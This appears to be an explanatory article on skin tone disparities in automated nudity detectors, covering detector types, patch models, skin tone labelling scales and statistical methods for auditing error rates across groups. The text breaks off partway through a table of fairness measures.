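# Skin tone disparities in automated nudity detection, and whether patch models for particular groups repair them

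## How nudity detectors work and what a patch model is

A nudity detector, or NSFW ("not safe for work") classifier, is a computer model that scores an image for nudity or sexual content. Whoever runs it picks a cut-off, and software then removes, hides or blurs the images that score higher. Detectors sometimes flag harmless pictures and sometimes miss nude ones, and both mistakes can happen more often for some skin tones than for others. Skin tone means the apparent lightness and hue of the skin in an image, which is not the same as race or ethnicity. One possible repair is to leave the detector unchanged and add a second model, called a patch model, for the people the detector serves badly.

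Social media platforms and forum software such as Discourse run nudity detectors on the pictures people upload. Builders of image generators use them at two points, according to Akyon and Temizel's *State-of-the-Art in Nudity Classification* (2023). The safety checker from LAION, an organisation that publishes very large image collections, removes unwanted pictures from training data, while the checker in the image generator Stable Diffusion screens what the finished model produces. Phones have detectors too. Apple's Communication Safety, which dates from 2021, can warn children, blur a picture and offer safety resources, according to Tech Times UK's *UK To Force Apple and Google To Stop Kids Viewing Explicit Images* (2026). Google Messages on Android can blur nude images and warn about them, and does all the classifying on the phone. Siddiqui's *More Android apps could soon save you from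 sending accidental nudes* (2026) reports that Google forces the setting on for supervised users and is working to bring it to the photo picker that many other apps use. In June 2026 the British government gave Apple and Google three months to start blocking nude images on children's devices, according to its announcement *New plans to stop children taking sharing or viewing nude images*. On 8 September the culture secretary told Parliament that the companies' offers fell short and committed the government to primary legislation (*Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*, 2026). As of that month ministers were still preparing the bill, with no date beyond "as soon as possible", and said they would reassess the need for it if the companies acted first.

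### Kinds of detector

The oldest detectors count skin. Software goes through the image pixel by pixel, marks every pixel whose colour falls inside a fixed range, and calls the image nude if it has marked enough of them. Emon (2020), in *A Novel Nudity Detection Algorithm for Web and Mobile Application Development*, gives a complete rule of this type, short enough to work through by hand. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value (R, G, B) from 0 to 255. From these one can compute a hue H, which is an angle on the colour wheel, and a saturation S, which measures how far the colour is from grey. A pixel counts as skin if

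One rule for detecting skin by color classifies a pixel as skin if its red, green and blue values satisfy R > 95, G > 40, B > 20, R > G, R > B and |R − G| > 15, and its hue and saturation satisfy 0 ≤ H ≤ 50 and 0.23 ≤ S ≤ 0.78.

If the software finds no face, it classifies the image as nude when skin pixels make up more than 38% of it. If it finds a face, it classifies the image as nude when the face contains less than 15% of the skin pixels, on the theory that a lot of skin elsewhere means an undressed body.

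Some invented pixels show where the rule fails. Light skin in good light, at (224, 172, 140), passes every test. When the light is dimmed to 40%, the same skin is at about (90, 69, 56). Its hue and saturation barely change, but it fails because its red value is now below 95. Dark skin at (90, 56, 40) also fails only the red test. Very pale or overexposed skin at (250, 225, 210) fails because its saturation, 0.16, is too low. The rule also misclassifies sand at (210, 180, 140) as skin.

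Emon cites research which found that skin tones are similar in colour and differ mainly in intensity. That would favour relying on hue, but the rule still requires a minimum red value, which excludes dark and dimly lit skin. In Emon's test, the rule found 94.89% of about 5.6 million hand-labelled skin pixels and wrongly marked 7.24% of the non-skin pixels as skin. Emon does not break down the detection rate by skin tone, so the missed 5% could be spread evenly across skin tones or could be almost entirely dark skin.

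The result depends on which skin pixels the detector misses. In a nude picture without a face, missed pixels lower the skin share towards 38%, and the image may pass. If the face is in shadow and bare arms are in the sun, the face's share shrinks, and a clothed person can be flagged. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, list lighting and skin colour among the known weaknesses of these methods, along with the preset ratio, which gives wrong results for people in bikinis and especially for people with bigger bodies.

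The ratio is still used for measurement. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), which measures sexualised content in generated images, divides the area of exposed body skin by the area of the whole visible person. It excludes the face from the skin area so that portraits don't inflate the ratio. A trained segmentation model finds the skin, so no one has to specify a colour range.

Convolutional neural networks, which learn from labelled examples, replaced the colour rules in most detectors. The network takes an image, usually shrunk to a fixed size, and outputs either one score for "unsafe" or one score per category. Its early layers respond to edges and textures, and later ones to larger shapes. Together they turn the image into a list of numbers, called its representation, from which the last layer computes the output. Riccio and colleagues tested three public models of this kind: Yahoo's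 OpenNSFW2; Private Detector, from the dating app Bumble; and an earlier classifier from the NudeNet project. The NudeNet classifier's first round of training used 160,000 images that Yahoo's model had labelled automatically, so it may well have learned some of that model's mistakes.

Other classifiers take the same input and give the same output but use a vision transformer, which cuts the image into small squares and works out how they relate to one another. In a 2023 comparison, Akyon and Temizel found that a transformer did slightly worse than the convolutional networks, though they trained every model for only six rounds and attributed the gap partly to slow learning. Transformers do not always do worse. The detector made by the image company Freepik and used in *Bias at the End of the Score* is a transformer that sorts images into neutral, low, medium and high. The paper describes it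 as the most accurate public detector, especially on generated pictures.

Some detectors save computation by using another model's representation of an image. CLIP, an OpenAI network that learned to match pictures with captions, turns any image into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Images with similar content get similar lists. NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier*, a tool for filtering training datasets, is a small network that takes a CLIP embedding and returns a score from 0 to 1. If a dataset's embeddings have already been computed, running the classifier takes little extra computation, even for a billion pictures. But the classifier never receives the pixels, so if CLIP's embedding lost the difference between dark skin and dark cloth in poor light, training the classifier could not recover it.

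CLIP also gives embeddings to words, which means one can skip the classifier and compare the image with a list of forbidden concepts. The Stable Diffusion checker works this way. For an image embedding v and a stored concept embedding cᵢ it computes the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(v, cᵢ) = (v · cᵢ) / (‖v‖ ‖cᵢ‖),

and blocks the picture if the result exceeds that concept's own threshold tᵢ for any i. So an embedding goes in, and a list of similarities and a yes or no come out. Much then hangs on which concepts someone put on the list. Riccio and colleagues used CLIP without further training to tell artistic nudes from pornography and got better results on art than with the ordinary classifiers, which had only visual information to go on.

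Body-part detectors produce more detailed output. Bedapudi's *NudeNet* is an open-source detector that returns a list of the body parts and faces it finds in an image, each with a label, a score and a box marking its location. The 18 labels are for covered and exposed parts and for male and female faces. Bedapudi's sample output includes an exposed belly with a score of 0.80 and a female face with a score of 0.79. The operator has to write a rule about which labels make a picture count as nude. If the rule forbids exposed female breasts but allows male ones, for instance, the outcome depends on whether the model identified the person's sex correctly.

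Vision-language models are chatbots that take an image together with a written question, such as whether the image breaks a platform's rule on nudity. They answer in text, which software or a second model has to turn into a decision. An operator can change the policy by rewriting the question, without retraining the model. But a written answer has no score, so the operator can't set a threshold without access to the probability the model assigned to "yes". *UnsafeBench* (2024), a test of 10,000 images in 11 categories of unsafe content, compares three classifiers of this type with five conventional ones, including NudeNet and the Stable Diffusion filter.

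### Scores, thresholds and the two errors

The forum software Discourse, for example, uses a detector's scores to flag posts. The detector returns separate scores for drawings, hentai, porn and "sexy" images. A forum's administrator sets a threshold for each, and the software flags a post when a score passes its threshold. If automatic flagging is off, Discourse only stores the results.

Suppose a detector has gone through 1,000 images, 100 of them nude, with these (invented) results:

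| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nude images | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe images | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe images that the detector wrongly flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of nude images it misses, here 10 of 100, or 10%. Recall is one minus the FNR, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged images that are nude, here 90 of 135, or 67%. Precision is low despite the 5% FPR because safe images outnumber nude ones nine to one.

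Precision depends on the mix of images as well as on the detector. If only 20 of 1,000 images are nude, this detector will catch 18 of them and wrongly flag 49 of the other 980. Its FPR and FNR have not changed, but its precision has fallen to 27%. A detector with identical error rates for two groups of people can therefore have very different precision for each if a smaller share of one group's pictures contain nudity.

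Lowering the threshold catches more nude images but also flags more safe ones. The makers of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images, said they made this trade-off when they labelled its images with CLIP, "reducing false negatives at the cost of more false positives". *Multimodal datasets* (2021), a critique of LAION-400M, nevertheless finds the label unreliable for filtering and reports that searches for words like "Desi", "Nun" and "Latina" repeatedly returned sexual images.

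Changing a detector's threshold only trades one type of error for the other, so a lower false positive rate alone doesn't make a detector better. Riccio and colleagues tested their three models on 3,173 artistic nudes, which they counted as safe, and 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit. Private Detector flagged 7.4% of the art, compared with 35.8% for OpenNSFW2. But it also flagged only 72.2% of the pornography, compared with 94.7% for OpenNSFW2, so it was mostly more permissive. The NudeNet classifier flagged 8.0% of the art and 95.8% of the pornography, improving on OpenNSFW2 in both respects, which a change of threshold cannot do.

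All these rates depend on the definition of nudity used. If Riccio and colleagues had counted artistic nudes as unsafe, the false alarms they reported would have been correct detections. Akyon and Temizel had a similar problem with the label "sexy", which covers some explicit nudity in one of their datasets and none in another. When they tested the LAION checker on both, its F1 score for "sexy" images (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) was 0.623 on the first dataset and 0.855 on the second. Some of that difference probably comes from the labels rather than the images.

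False alarms affect people who have done nothing wrong. The campaign group Don't Delete Art gave Riccio and colleagues 143 artworks by almost 80 artists that platforms, most often Instagram, had censored between 2016 and 2023. Those artists found out, but people whose pictures are filtered out of a training dataset never do. A group that loses more of its harmless pictures this way also has fewer examples in the data for the next model. Under the British plan, whose principles appear in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026), filters would be on by default and would cover the camera and third-party apps. A false alarm could then stop a teenager from taking an ordinary picture at the beach, and an adult would have to verify their age to get past the filter.

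Missed images hurt people whose intimate pictures circulate without their consent, and children whom someone is pressing for pictures. The same department cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity whose Report Remove service received 19 reports of sexual extortion in 2022 and 394 in 2025. A phone that misses a nude image gives no warning and blocks nothing. If it misses more images of children with dark skin, the same setting protects them less than their classmates with lighter skin. The group with more false alarms is not necessarily the group with more misses. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) found more mispredictions for people with lighter skin, but this does not show whose nude images are missed more often.

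### What a patch model is

Say an operator finds that a detector does well on most images and badly on a group one can describe, such as dark skin in dim light. Retraining might fix it. But the operator may not have the training data, and if another company supplies the detector, may not have access to its insides either. A patch works from the outside, and the patched system has four parts:

- the base detector, which scores every image just as it did before;
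- the gate, a rule or model that picks out the images that should also go to the patch, for example by estimating skin tone;
- the patch, an extra detector trained for the group in question;
- a rule that combines the two scores into one.

In the simplest version the patch's score replaces the base detector's wherever the gate opens. Write b(x) for the base detector's score on image x, p(x) for the patch's score, and g(x) for the gate, which is 1 when open and 0 when closed. The final score is

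s(x) = (1 − g(x)) · b(x) + g(x) · p(x).

A gate value between 0 and 1 gives a weighted average of the two scores. Other rules include taking the higher score. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the base detector gives 0.35 to a nude photograph of a dark-skinned person in a dim room. The base detector alone misses the image, but with the gate open and a patch score of 0.80, the system flags it. When the gate is shut, the result is the same as without the patch. Fine-tuning the base detector doesn't guarantee this, because it changes the weights used to compute every score.

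The gate makes mistakes too, and the patch cannot correct them. If the base detector has a recall of 70% for a group and the patch has 95%, but the gate recognises only 80% of the group's nude images, the group's recall is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. Even that figure assumes that the gate's failures are unrelated to how hard an image is to classify. A photograph too dark for the base detector may also be too dark for the gate, in which case the images on which the patch would help most never reach it. The gate can also send the patch images of people outside the group, for whom it was not trained.

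"Patch model" is a descriptive label, not a settled technical term. Researchers describe similar arrangements as group-specific or decoupled classifiers, or as experts with a router. Some also use "patching" to mean editing a model's own weights, whereas a patch model leaves the base detector unchanged. In work on vision transformers, a patch is one of the small squares into which the model cuts an image.

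## Labelling skin tone in images

To compare a detector's errors across skin tones, an auditor first has to sort the images by skin tone. Few images come with that information, so a person has to judge it by eye or software has to compute it from the pixels. Sorting mistakes affect the measured error rates. Suppose a detector misses 10% of the nude images of lighter-skinned people and 20% of those of darker-skinned people, with equally many images in each group. If the auditor puts one image in five into the wrong group at random, the measured rates will be 12% and 18%, a gap of 6 percentage points instead of 10.

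The auditor also has to decide whether a label describes true skin tone, which belongs to the person, or apparent skin tone, which changes with the light and the camera, a distinction made in *TrueSkin* (Lu, 2025). *Beyond Skin Tone* (Thong, Joniak and Xiang, 2023) favours apparent colour for testing vision models, because that is what a model receives. Both matter for nudity detectors. The detector receives only pixels, but its errors take pictures or protection away from a person, whose true skin tone is the same in every photograph. If an audit mixes up the two, its results won't show whether a detector fails on dark skin or in dim light.

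### Fitzpatrick types and lighter/darker labels

The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised his scale in 1975 to help doctors choose doses of ultraviolet light for treating skin disease. It sorts people by how their skin reacts to the sun, from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which never burns. The original four types covered only white skin, and types V and VI followed in 1988. Computer vision researchers took up the scale after *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) used it to show that commercial software for guessing gender from faces erred most often on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged that the scale leans towards light skin, since three of its six types can describe people perceived as White.

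A Fitzpatrick type properly comes from asking people how they burn and tan. Annotators can't ask the people in a photograph, so they guess from the picture. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2021) argues that these guesses are not Fitzpatrick types. Even self-reported types predicted skin colour badly in its data. Howard and colleagues measured the faces of 345 volunteers with a colormeter, a hand-held device that lights a small patch of skin and records its colour. Self-reported type accounted for 48% of the variation in lightness, while self-reported race alone accounted for 72%. *Seeing Skin Tone Differently* (Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues, 2026) found a closer match among 52 volunteers, with a correlation of −0.88 between self-reported type and one instrument's reading. But the researchers had recruited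 extra people with very light and very dark skin, which tends to strengthen a correlation.

Buolamwini and Gebru merged types I to III into "lighter" and types IV to VI into "darker". This suited their photographs, which showed members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. They chose these countries because most people there are at opposite ends of the scale. Pictures from the web include many people in the middle, where a lighter/darker label depends on telling type III from type IV. When Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, had three non-experts label faces, the annotators could hardly tell these two types apart, so the team merged them.

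Sorting people into two broad groups can also hide disparities within a group. If a detector misses 5% of 200 nude images of people with type IV skin and 20% of 100 images of people with types V and VI, the combined "darker" group has a miss rate of 10%. This hides the fact that the miss rate for people with the darkest skin is four times the rate for those with type IV. Leu and colleagues' audit of nudity detectors uses binary labels of this kind.

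### Race categories

A race label records the social group a person belongs to, or the one an annotator thinks they belong to. Race labels are the right choice when the concern is discrimination against a racial group, and a model card from OpenAI (a developer's description of its model) uses them. Race is also associated with differences in hair and facial features, which a detector may respond to.

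Race is an imperfect guide to skin tone. Buolamwini and Gebru note that skin tone varies widely within a racial category, and that the categories differ between countries and change over time. Howard and colleagues found that race predicted skin lightness well, but their sample contained only Black and White volunteers, which makes the prediction easier.

Researchers don't always distinguish skin tone from race. In *Skin Deep*, Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023) reviewed 50 computer vision papers with skin tone labels and found four that used race words as the labels. One of these sorted people into "Caucasians", "Yellows" and "Blacks". Only nine of the 50 papers described their labelling in detail, analysed its uncertainty and reported how many people of each skin tone they included.

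### The Monk scale

The sociologist Ellis Monk developed his ten-step scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest), with Google, which released it in 2022. Annotators match a person to coloured examples, so the scale is based on how skin looks rather than how easily it burns. It comes as shaded spheres for people who label images and as flat swatches for people who need exact colour values.

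The Monk scale's ten colours have a weak basis. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, write that the method used to develop them is not public, and *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization* (2026) adds that they were developed under uncalibrated lighting. Cook and colleagues asked about 1,750 volunteers to pick the swatch closest to their own skin, then compared the swatch with a colormeter reading. The lighter swatches matched especially badly. Even so, Monk ratings followed measured colour better than Fitzpatrick types did. A statistical model that included measured colour and race accounted for 57% of the variation in Monk ratings, against 30% for Fitzpatrick types.

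### Computing a label from the pixels

Software can replace the annotators. It finds the skin pixels and converts their red, green and blue values to L\*a\*b\*, a colour space designed to approximate the differences people see. L\* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The a\* value runs from green to red and the b\* value from blue to yellow, with red and yellow positive. The individual typology angle (ITA) combines lightness and yellowness:

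ITA = arctan((L\* − 50)/b\*) × 180/π.

The factor 180/π converts the result to degrees, and a higher angle means lighter skin. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* gives the usual limits:

| ITA | Category |
|---|---|
| 55° or more | Very light |
| 41° to 55° | Light |
| 28° to 41° | Intermediate |
| 10° to 28° | Tan |
| −30° to 10° | Brown |
| Below −30° | Dark |

*A colorimetric comparison of sunless with natural skin tan* reports that the original version had no category darker than brown and was based on a large sample of White people. *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity* omits the minus sign from the last limit, so anyone copying the limits should check that value.

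Skin with L\* = 60 and b\* = 18 has an ITA of arctan(10/18), or about 29°, which makes it intermediate. If a photograph renders the same skin 8 units darker, at L\* = 52 with b\* unchanged, the ITA falls to arctan(2/18), or about 6°. The label then changes from intermediate to brown, skipping the tan category.

Eight units is small compared with the variation in real photographs. Howard and colleagues compared photographs of the same people taken with various cameras on various days, in a room with constant office lighting. The lightness of one person's face ranged over 38 or 39 units on average, three times the difference between the averages for Black and White volunteers. With b\* at 18, a range of 38 units centred on L\* = 50 runs from an ITA of 47° (light) to −47° (dark).

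The correlation between lightness in the photographs and the colormeter reading rose with tighter controls. It was 0.45 at first, 0.78 when the researchers used photographs from a single day and adjusted for each camera, and 0.92 when they used one camera and corrected against a grey background. An auditor working with images from the web cannot apply any of these controls.

These errors bias a comparison as well as adding noise to it. If the auditor sorts images by ITA, dim photographs will fall into the dark group whatever the person's skin tone. A detector that performs poorly in dim light will then appear to perform poorly on dark skin.

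Poor measurements of skin lightness can also make its effects look like effects of race, as Howard and colleagues showed with a simulation. They simulated face recognition scores that depended on lightness, age and gender but not on race, then used a statistical procedure to select the factors that mattered. With colormeter readings, the procedure selected lightness in 97.2% of runs and race in 16.5%. With lightness measured from the uncontrolled photographs, it selected lightness in only 29.2% and race in 99.6%.

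Finding the skin in an image also introduces errors. Emon's colour rule rejects dark pixels, so a dark-skinned person would be labelled as lighter than they are or not labelled.

ITA also ignores a\*, so it can't separate reddish from yellowish skin. Thong and colleagues therefore measure lightness together with a hue angle, arctan(b\*/a\*). They call skin light when L\* is above 60 and yellow when the hue angle is above 55°. In a collection of 30,000 celebrity faces, 25.6% were dark by this measure, but only 6.3% were both dark and yellow, so a test on that collection could miss a failure on dark, yellowish skin. But adding hue doubles the number of groups, and measured hue shifts with the colour of the light.

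Instruments can also disagree about skin tone. Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues measured the same foreheads with two commercial devices. Each device gave nearly the same reading when the researchers repeated a measurement, but the two differed by about 36° of ITA on average. One participant who reported type I skin got a reading of −32°, which is in the dark category.

Trained classifiers can use the rest of the picture to judge the lighting. On Lu's images, which have six skin tone classes, a method based on ITA labelled 24.8% correctly, and a network trained on the dataset labelled 74.2% correctly. General-purpose vision-language models scored between 40% and 49% and tended to choose labels that were too light. About three quarters of Lu's images came from an image generator, so results on ordinary photographs may differ.

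In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) trained a network to assign Monk steps to faces. It assigned the exact step for 43% of their test images and came within one step for 87%, but these figures fell to 27% and 70% on another dataset, FACET. An existing colour-based tool did little better than guessing on their images.

### How well annotators agree

*Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023) reports the most encouraging results for human labels. The team, which included Monk, asked trained annotators in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana to rate 1,515 images of 19 people. Within each region, the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 for perfect agreement and near 0 for none, was between 0.86 and 0.94. The median rating across regions was within one step of Monk's own for 18 of the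 19 people, and the average distance from Monk's ratings was 0.78 steps in both good and bad light. Agreement was about as high on 41,471 everyday photographs.

Annotators can have a high ICC and still often choose different steps. Matias and colleagues had three people label 1,000 individuals, 100 for each Monk step. The ICC was 0.939, but the annotators chose the same step only 38.8% of the time and came within one step of each other 88% of the time. Sampling evenly across the scale probably raised the ICC, which increases when the people being rated differ more. In *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales*, three annotators had an ICC of only 0.64 with the Monk scale and 0.66 with Fitzpatrick types, and both estimates were very uncertain.

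Skin tone labels vary with where annotators live. Schumann and colleagues also recruited professional photographers, and for one person, those in India mostly chose steps 3 to 5, while those in the United States chose 5 to 7. If an audit used annotators from a single country, they could agree closely with each other and still put the boundary between groups in a different place than annotators elsewhere would.

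Cook and colleagues found that people judging skin tone from photographs allow well for differences between cameras but are influenced by the subject's race. About 1,500 volunteers rated photographs of eight people, taken with three cameras. One camera made the faces 21.7 units darker than another did, but the Monk ratings changed by less than a third of a step. An ITA computed from the pixels would have changed category. But Asian, Black, Hispanic and White volunteers all rated Black subjects about two steps darker than White subjects with the same measured lightness. Eight subjects are too few to estimate the size of this effect precisely, but if it is anywhere near two steps, skin tone labels partly reflect race.

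In the self-rating experiment, volunteers who saw the Monk scale on a screen with a white background chose swatches 0.7 steps lighter than those who saw it on a grey background.

### Few categories or many

Schumann and colleagues favour ten steps because finer labels show more precisely where a system fails. *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* (Weir, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence for this from a melanoma detector. Its scores for harmless skin lesions differed more between distant Monk steps than between distant Fitzpatrick types, so Fitzpatrick labels alone would have shown a smaller disparity.

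Lu tried the Monk scale and the 36-shade von Luschan scale but abandoned both because annotators reached a consensus on fewer than 30% of the images. The dataset instead has six classes, named from "pale" to "dark", each with a description of how the skin looks in sunlight and in low light. Lafargue and colleagues also object that scales with many shades make it hard to separate groups and therefore to find bias.

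Dividing images among many skin tone steps can also leave some groups too small to compare. *Envisage* (2026), a study of software that previews the results of facial surgery, sorted 65 cases into the ten steps of the Monk scale. Five steps had no cases, one had a single case, and 58 cases fell on steps 5 and 6. The software seemed to do worse on step 7, but the four cases there were too few to tell whether the difference was real.

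Fewer categories may not improve agreement much, though. Matias and colleagues note that earlier dermatological studies found agreement below 40% on scales of six to eight tones, about the same as they found on a ten-tone scale. Barrett and colleagues found no significant difference in annotator agreement between the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales.

Auditors can avoid much of this dispute by collecting fine-grained labels and merging them for the analysis. They can combine steps 7 to 10 later, but they can't divide a "darker" group without labelling it again. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) goes further and treats skin tone as a continuous colour before forming groups. An auditor who draws the group boundaries after seeing the errors can make a gap appear or vanish, so auditors have to set the boundaries before they look at the errors.

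### What nude images add

Most of this research used pictures of faces, but many nude images don't show one. Barrett and colleagues found that annotators agreed less on pictures of skin without a whole face than on portraits. The faceless pictures came from a collection of skin diseases, which may have made them harder to judge. Hiding the face might also help annotators, since it removes some of the cues to race that seem to have swayed Cook and colleagues' volunteers. Classifiers trained on faces, like the one from Matias and colleagues, are poorly suited to pictures of a torso without a head. Lu's dataset does include full-body pictures and pictures without faces.

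Skin tone varies across the body, and nude images show much of it. Weir and colleagues had two raters assign Monk steps to 11 body sites on 64 patients in person. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.80 for the abdomen, inner upper arm and forearm. When they compared ratings from white-light photographs with ratings in person, kappa was 0.65 for the abdomen but 0.42 for the sole of the foot. Skin also looked lighter in the photographs, by 0.7 steps on average.

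The body part used to judge skin tone can bias the audit if it differs between nude and safe images. For example, if annotators judge nude images by the torso and clothed ones by a suntanned face, the same person could count as lighter in the test for missed nudity and darker in the test for false alarms.

Coloured light is common in bedrooms and clubs. Lu describes a portrait in strong red light in which only a small area in the middle of the face shows that the woman is pale. A formula that averages the skin pixels can't use that clue. For the earlier skin, with L\* = 60 and b\* = 18, bluish light that lowers b\* to 10 would raise the ITA from 29° to 45° and change the label from intermediate to light. Stronger blue light that lowers b\* to −5 would give an ITA of −63°, which is labelled dark, although the skin is as bright as before. ITA has no sensible meaning once b\* is near or below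 zero.

Make-up changes both the pixels in an image and how light or dark the skin looks to an annotator. Cook and colleagues cite research in which redder lips made a face look lighter and darker lips made it look darker. Make-up can also affect colormeter readings. Howard and colleagues took theirs without cleaning the skin, so any foundation was measured as skin. In a nude image, the annotator can at least compare the face with the neck and chest.

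Images with several people are harder to label. Averaging a light-skinned and a dark-skinned person gives a medium tone that neither of them has. Schumann and colleagues put a box around the person to rate, but they did not test whether other people in the picture affect the rating. Other people may well affect it, since surrounding colours change how raters see a patch of skin. Even with a label for each person, most detectors return one score for the whole image, so the auditor can't tell whose body raised it.

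### A labelling procedure

For an audit of a nudity detector, the evidence supports a procedure along these lines:

1. Make the main label the person's skin tone on the Monk scale, as annotators judge it after allowing for the light. If there are several photographs of someone, show them together and give the person one label.
2. Box each person and label them separately. Use images with one person, or with people from one group, for the main comparison, and report mixed images on their own.
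3. Train annotators on examples of every Monk step in good and bad light. Show them the boxed person and the whole image, with the scale on the same grey background each time. Tell them not to infer skin tone from race.
4. Have them judge the torso or inner arm where it is visible, in nude and safe images alike, and record which body part they used.
5. Collect ten ratings per image, two from each of five regions, as Schumann and colleagues advise for difficult pictures. Five are probably enough for well-lit ones. Keep every rating as well as the median.
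6. Record dim, overexposed and coloured light and heavy make-up in separate fields. Allow "cannot tell", and count how often annotators choose it for nude and for safe images.
7. Have annotators rate a sample again with the faces covered. If the ratings shift, the labels partly reflect race.
8. Compute L\*, a\* and b\* from the skin pixels as a record of apparent colour, and don't substitute them for the main label.
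9. Record race only where people have reported it themselves, and keep it in its own field.
10. Fix the groups before running the detector, for example steps 1–3, 4–6 and 7–10. Then repeat the analysis with each boundary moved by one step, because annotators often differ by that much.

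## Building a test set and comparing error rates

After defining the skin tone groups, an auditor needs a set of safe images and a set of nude images for each group. The safe images give the group's false positive rate, and the nude images give its false negative rate. Leu and colleagues measured only false positives because they knew of no properly annotated sets of nude images.

### Deciding what counts as nudity

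The auditor has to define nudity in writing before collecting any images. Akyon and Temizel recommend labels in layers, with "safe" or "nude" on top and subcategories such as lingerie or cleavage below, so that one set of labels can serve operators with different rules. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for filters whose rules change, splits a nudity policy into triggers and exemptions. Visible genitals and female nipples are triggers. Medical illustrations and nudity that comes from cultural customs or sports like sumo are exempt. An auditor who drops the cultural exemption moves photographs of some indigenous peoples from the safe set to the nude set, which can change the error rates of one skin tone group much more than another's.

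Legal definitions can be narrower. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act deals with intimate images published without consent. *BODYBENCH* (2026) summarises the Act's definition as requiring both exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts and an identifiable person.

The safe set should include pictures that are easy to mistake for nudity. *D-Scope* (2026), a study of how an image generator represents nudity, added 40 such images, such as pictures of swimwear, sports clothing and bare limbs. It also let annotators answer "uncertain" and left those images out of the scoring. If annotators in an audit hesitate most over dark skin in dim light, leaving out the uncertain images removes the ones the detector is most likely to get wrong, so the auditor should report how many images were excluded from each group.

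Leu and colleagues also ran their detectors on 11,685 pictures without people. A control set like this shows how often detectors raise false alarms when there is no body in the picture.

### Matching the groups

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 10% of swimwear images and 1% of other safe images, whatever the person's skin tone. If swimwear makes up 30% of the lighter group's safe images and 10% of the darker group's, the measured FPRs will be 3.7% and 1.9%. The lighter group's rate is about twice as high, even though the detector performs the same for both groups on each type of image.

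Matching removes this kind of gap. The auditor records gender, age, pose, amount of exposed skin and lighting for every image, then picks images so that each group has the same mix. The ratio from *Bias at the End of the Score* can be used for exposed skin, but someone should check it by eye, since the software that finds the skin may itself do worse on dark skin. Lighting matters because it affects other vision systems too. *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022) found that adding noise or blur to photographs reduced face detectors' accuracy more when the person was dimly lit, and also when the person had darker skin.

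Discarding images to get a match is a serious loss when nude images are scarce. The alternative is to compute the error rate separately for each type of image and average the rates with the same weights for every group. With a weight of 20% for swimwear, both groups in the example have an FPR of 2.8%.

The unmatched rates are still worth reporting. If people in one group post more beach photographs, they lose more pictures, and a matched comparison will hide this. Similarly, if cameras tend to underexpose dark skin, poor exposure is part of what dark-skinned users experience, and matching on light removes it from the comparison.

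### Running the detector and reporting intervals

The auditor should use the operator's threshold, since the gap between groups can grow, shrink or change direction as the threshold moves. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that the gap is zero at every threshold only if scores for nude images have the same distribution in each group, and so do scores for safe images. If the operator won't disclose the threshold, the auditor can report results for several, because choosing one after seeing the test results would let the auditor choose the size of the gap.

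Each rate then needs an interval. For two groups with error rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ images, the usual 95% interval for the gap is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

If a detector misses 15% of 200 nude images in one group and 10% of 200 in another, the gap is 5 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.5 to 11.5 points. Because the interval includes zero, the audit can't establish whether there is a disparity. Another way to get an interval is the bootstrap, in which software repeatedly resamples the test images with replacement and records how much the gap varies. If the test set has several pictures of the same person, the software should resample people instead of pictures, because the detector's results on pictures of one person tend to be similar.

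The formula is unreliable for small groups. Eden, in *Nudity detection in AI*, counted only 15 images of non-white women among the 90 nude images in a public test set. If a detector found all 15, the formula would give a recall of 100% with no uncertainty, though the true figure could plausibly be below 80%. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, use the ordinary method only when each group has at least 30 cases of each outcome, and otherwise use a Bayesian method that works for any size. By that rule, a group with an FPR of 1% needs about 3,000 safe images before the ordinary formula applies. They also show that some groups are too small to audit. When 90% of people overall get the unfavourable result, their test cannot detect a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35, even if every member gets that result.

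Intervals also help identify audit verdicts that might change under different numerical settings. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) ran fairness audits of the same models while varying these settings. The pass-or-fail verdict changed in 6 of the 17 cases where the interval included the pass mark, and in none of the 43 where it didn't.

Comparing many groups raises the chance of a false finding. With ten independent comparisons at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one spurious gap is about 40%. Dooley and colleagues therefore used a correction that requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

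### Fairness measures

There are several ways to say what it would mean for a detector to treat groups equally:

| Measure | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Equal FPR | The detector flags the same share of every group's safe images |
| Equal FNR | The detector misses the same share of every group's nude images |
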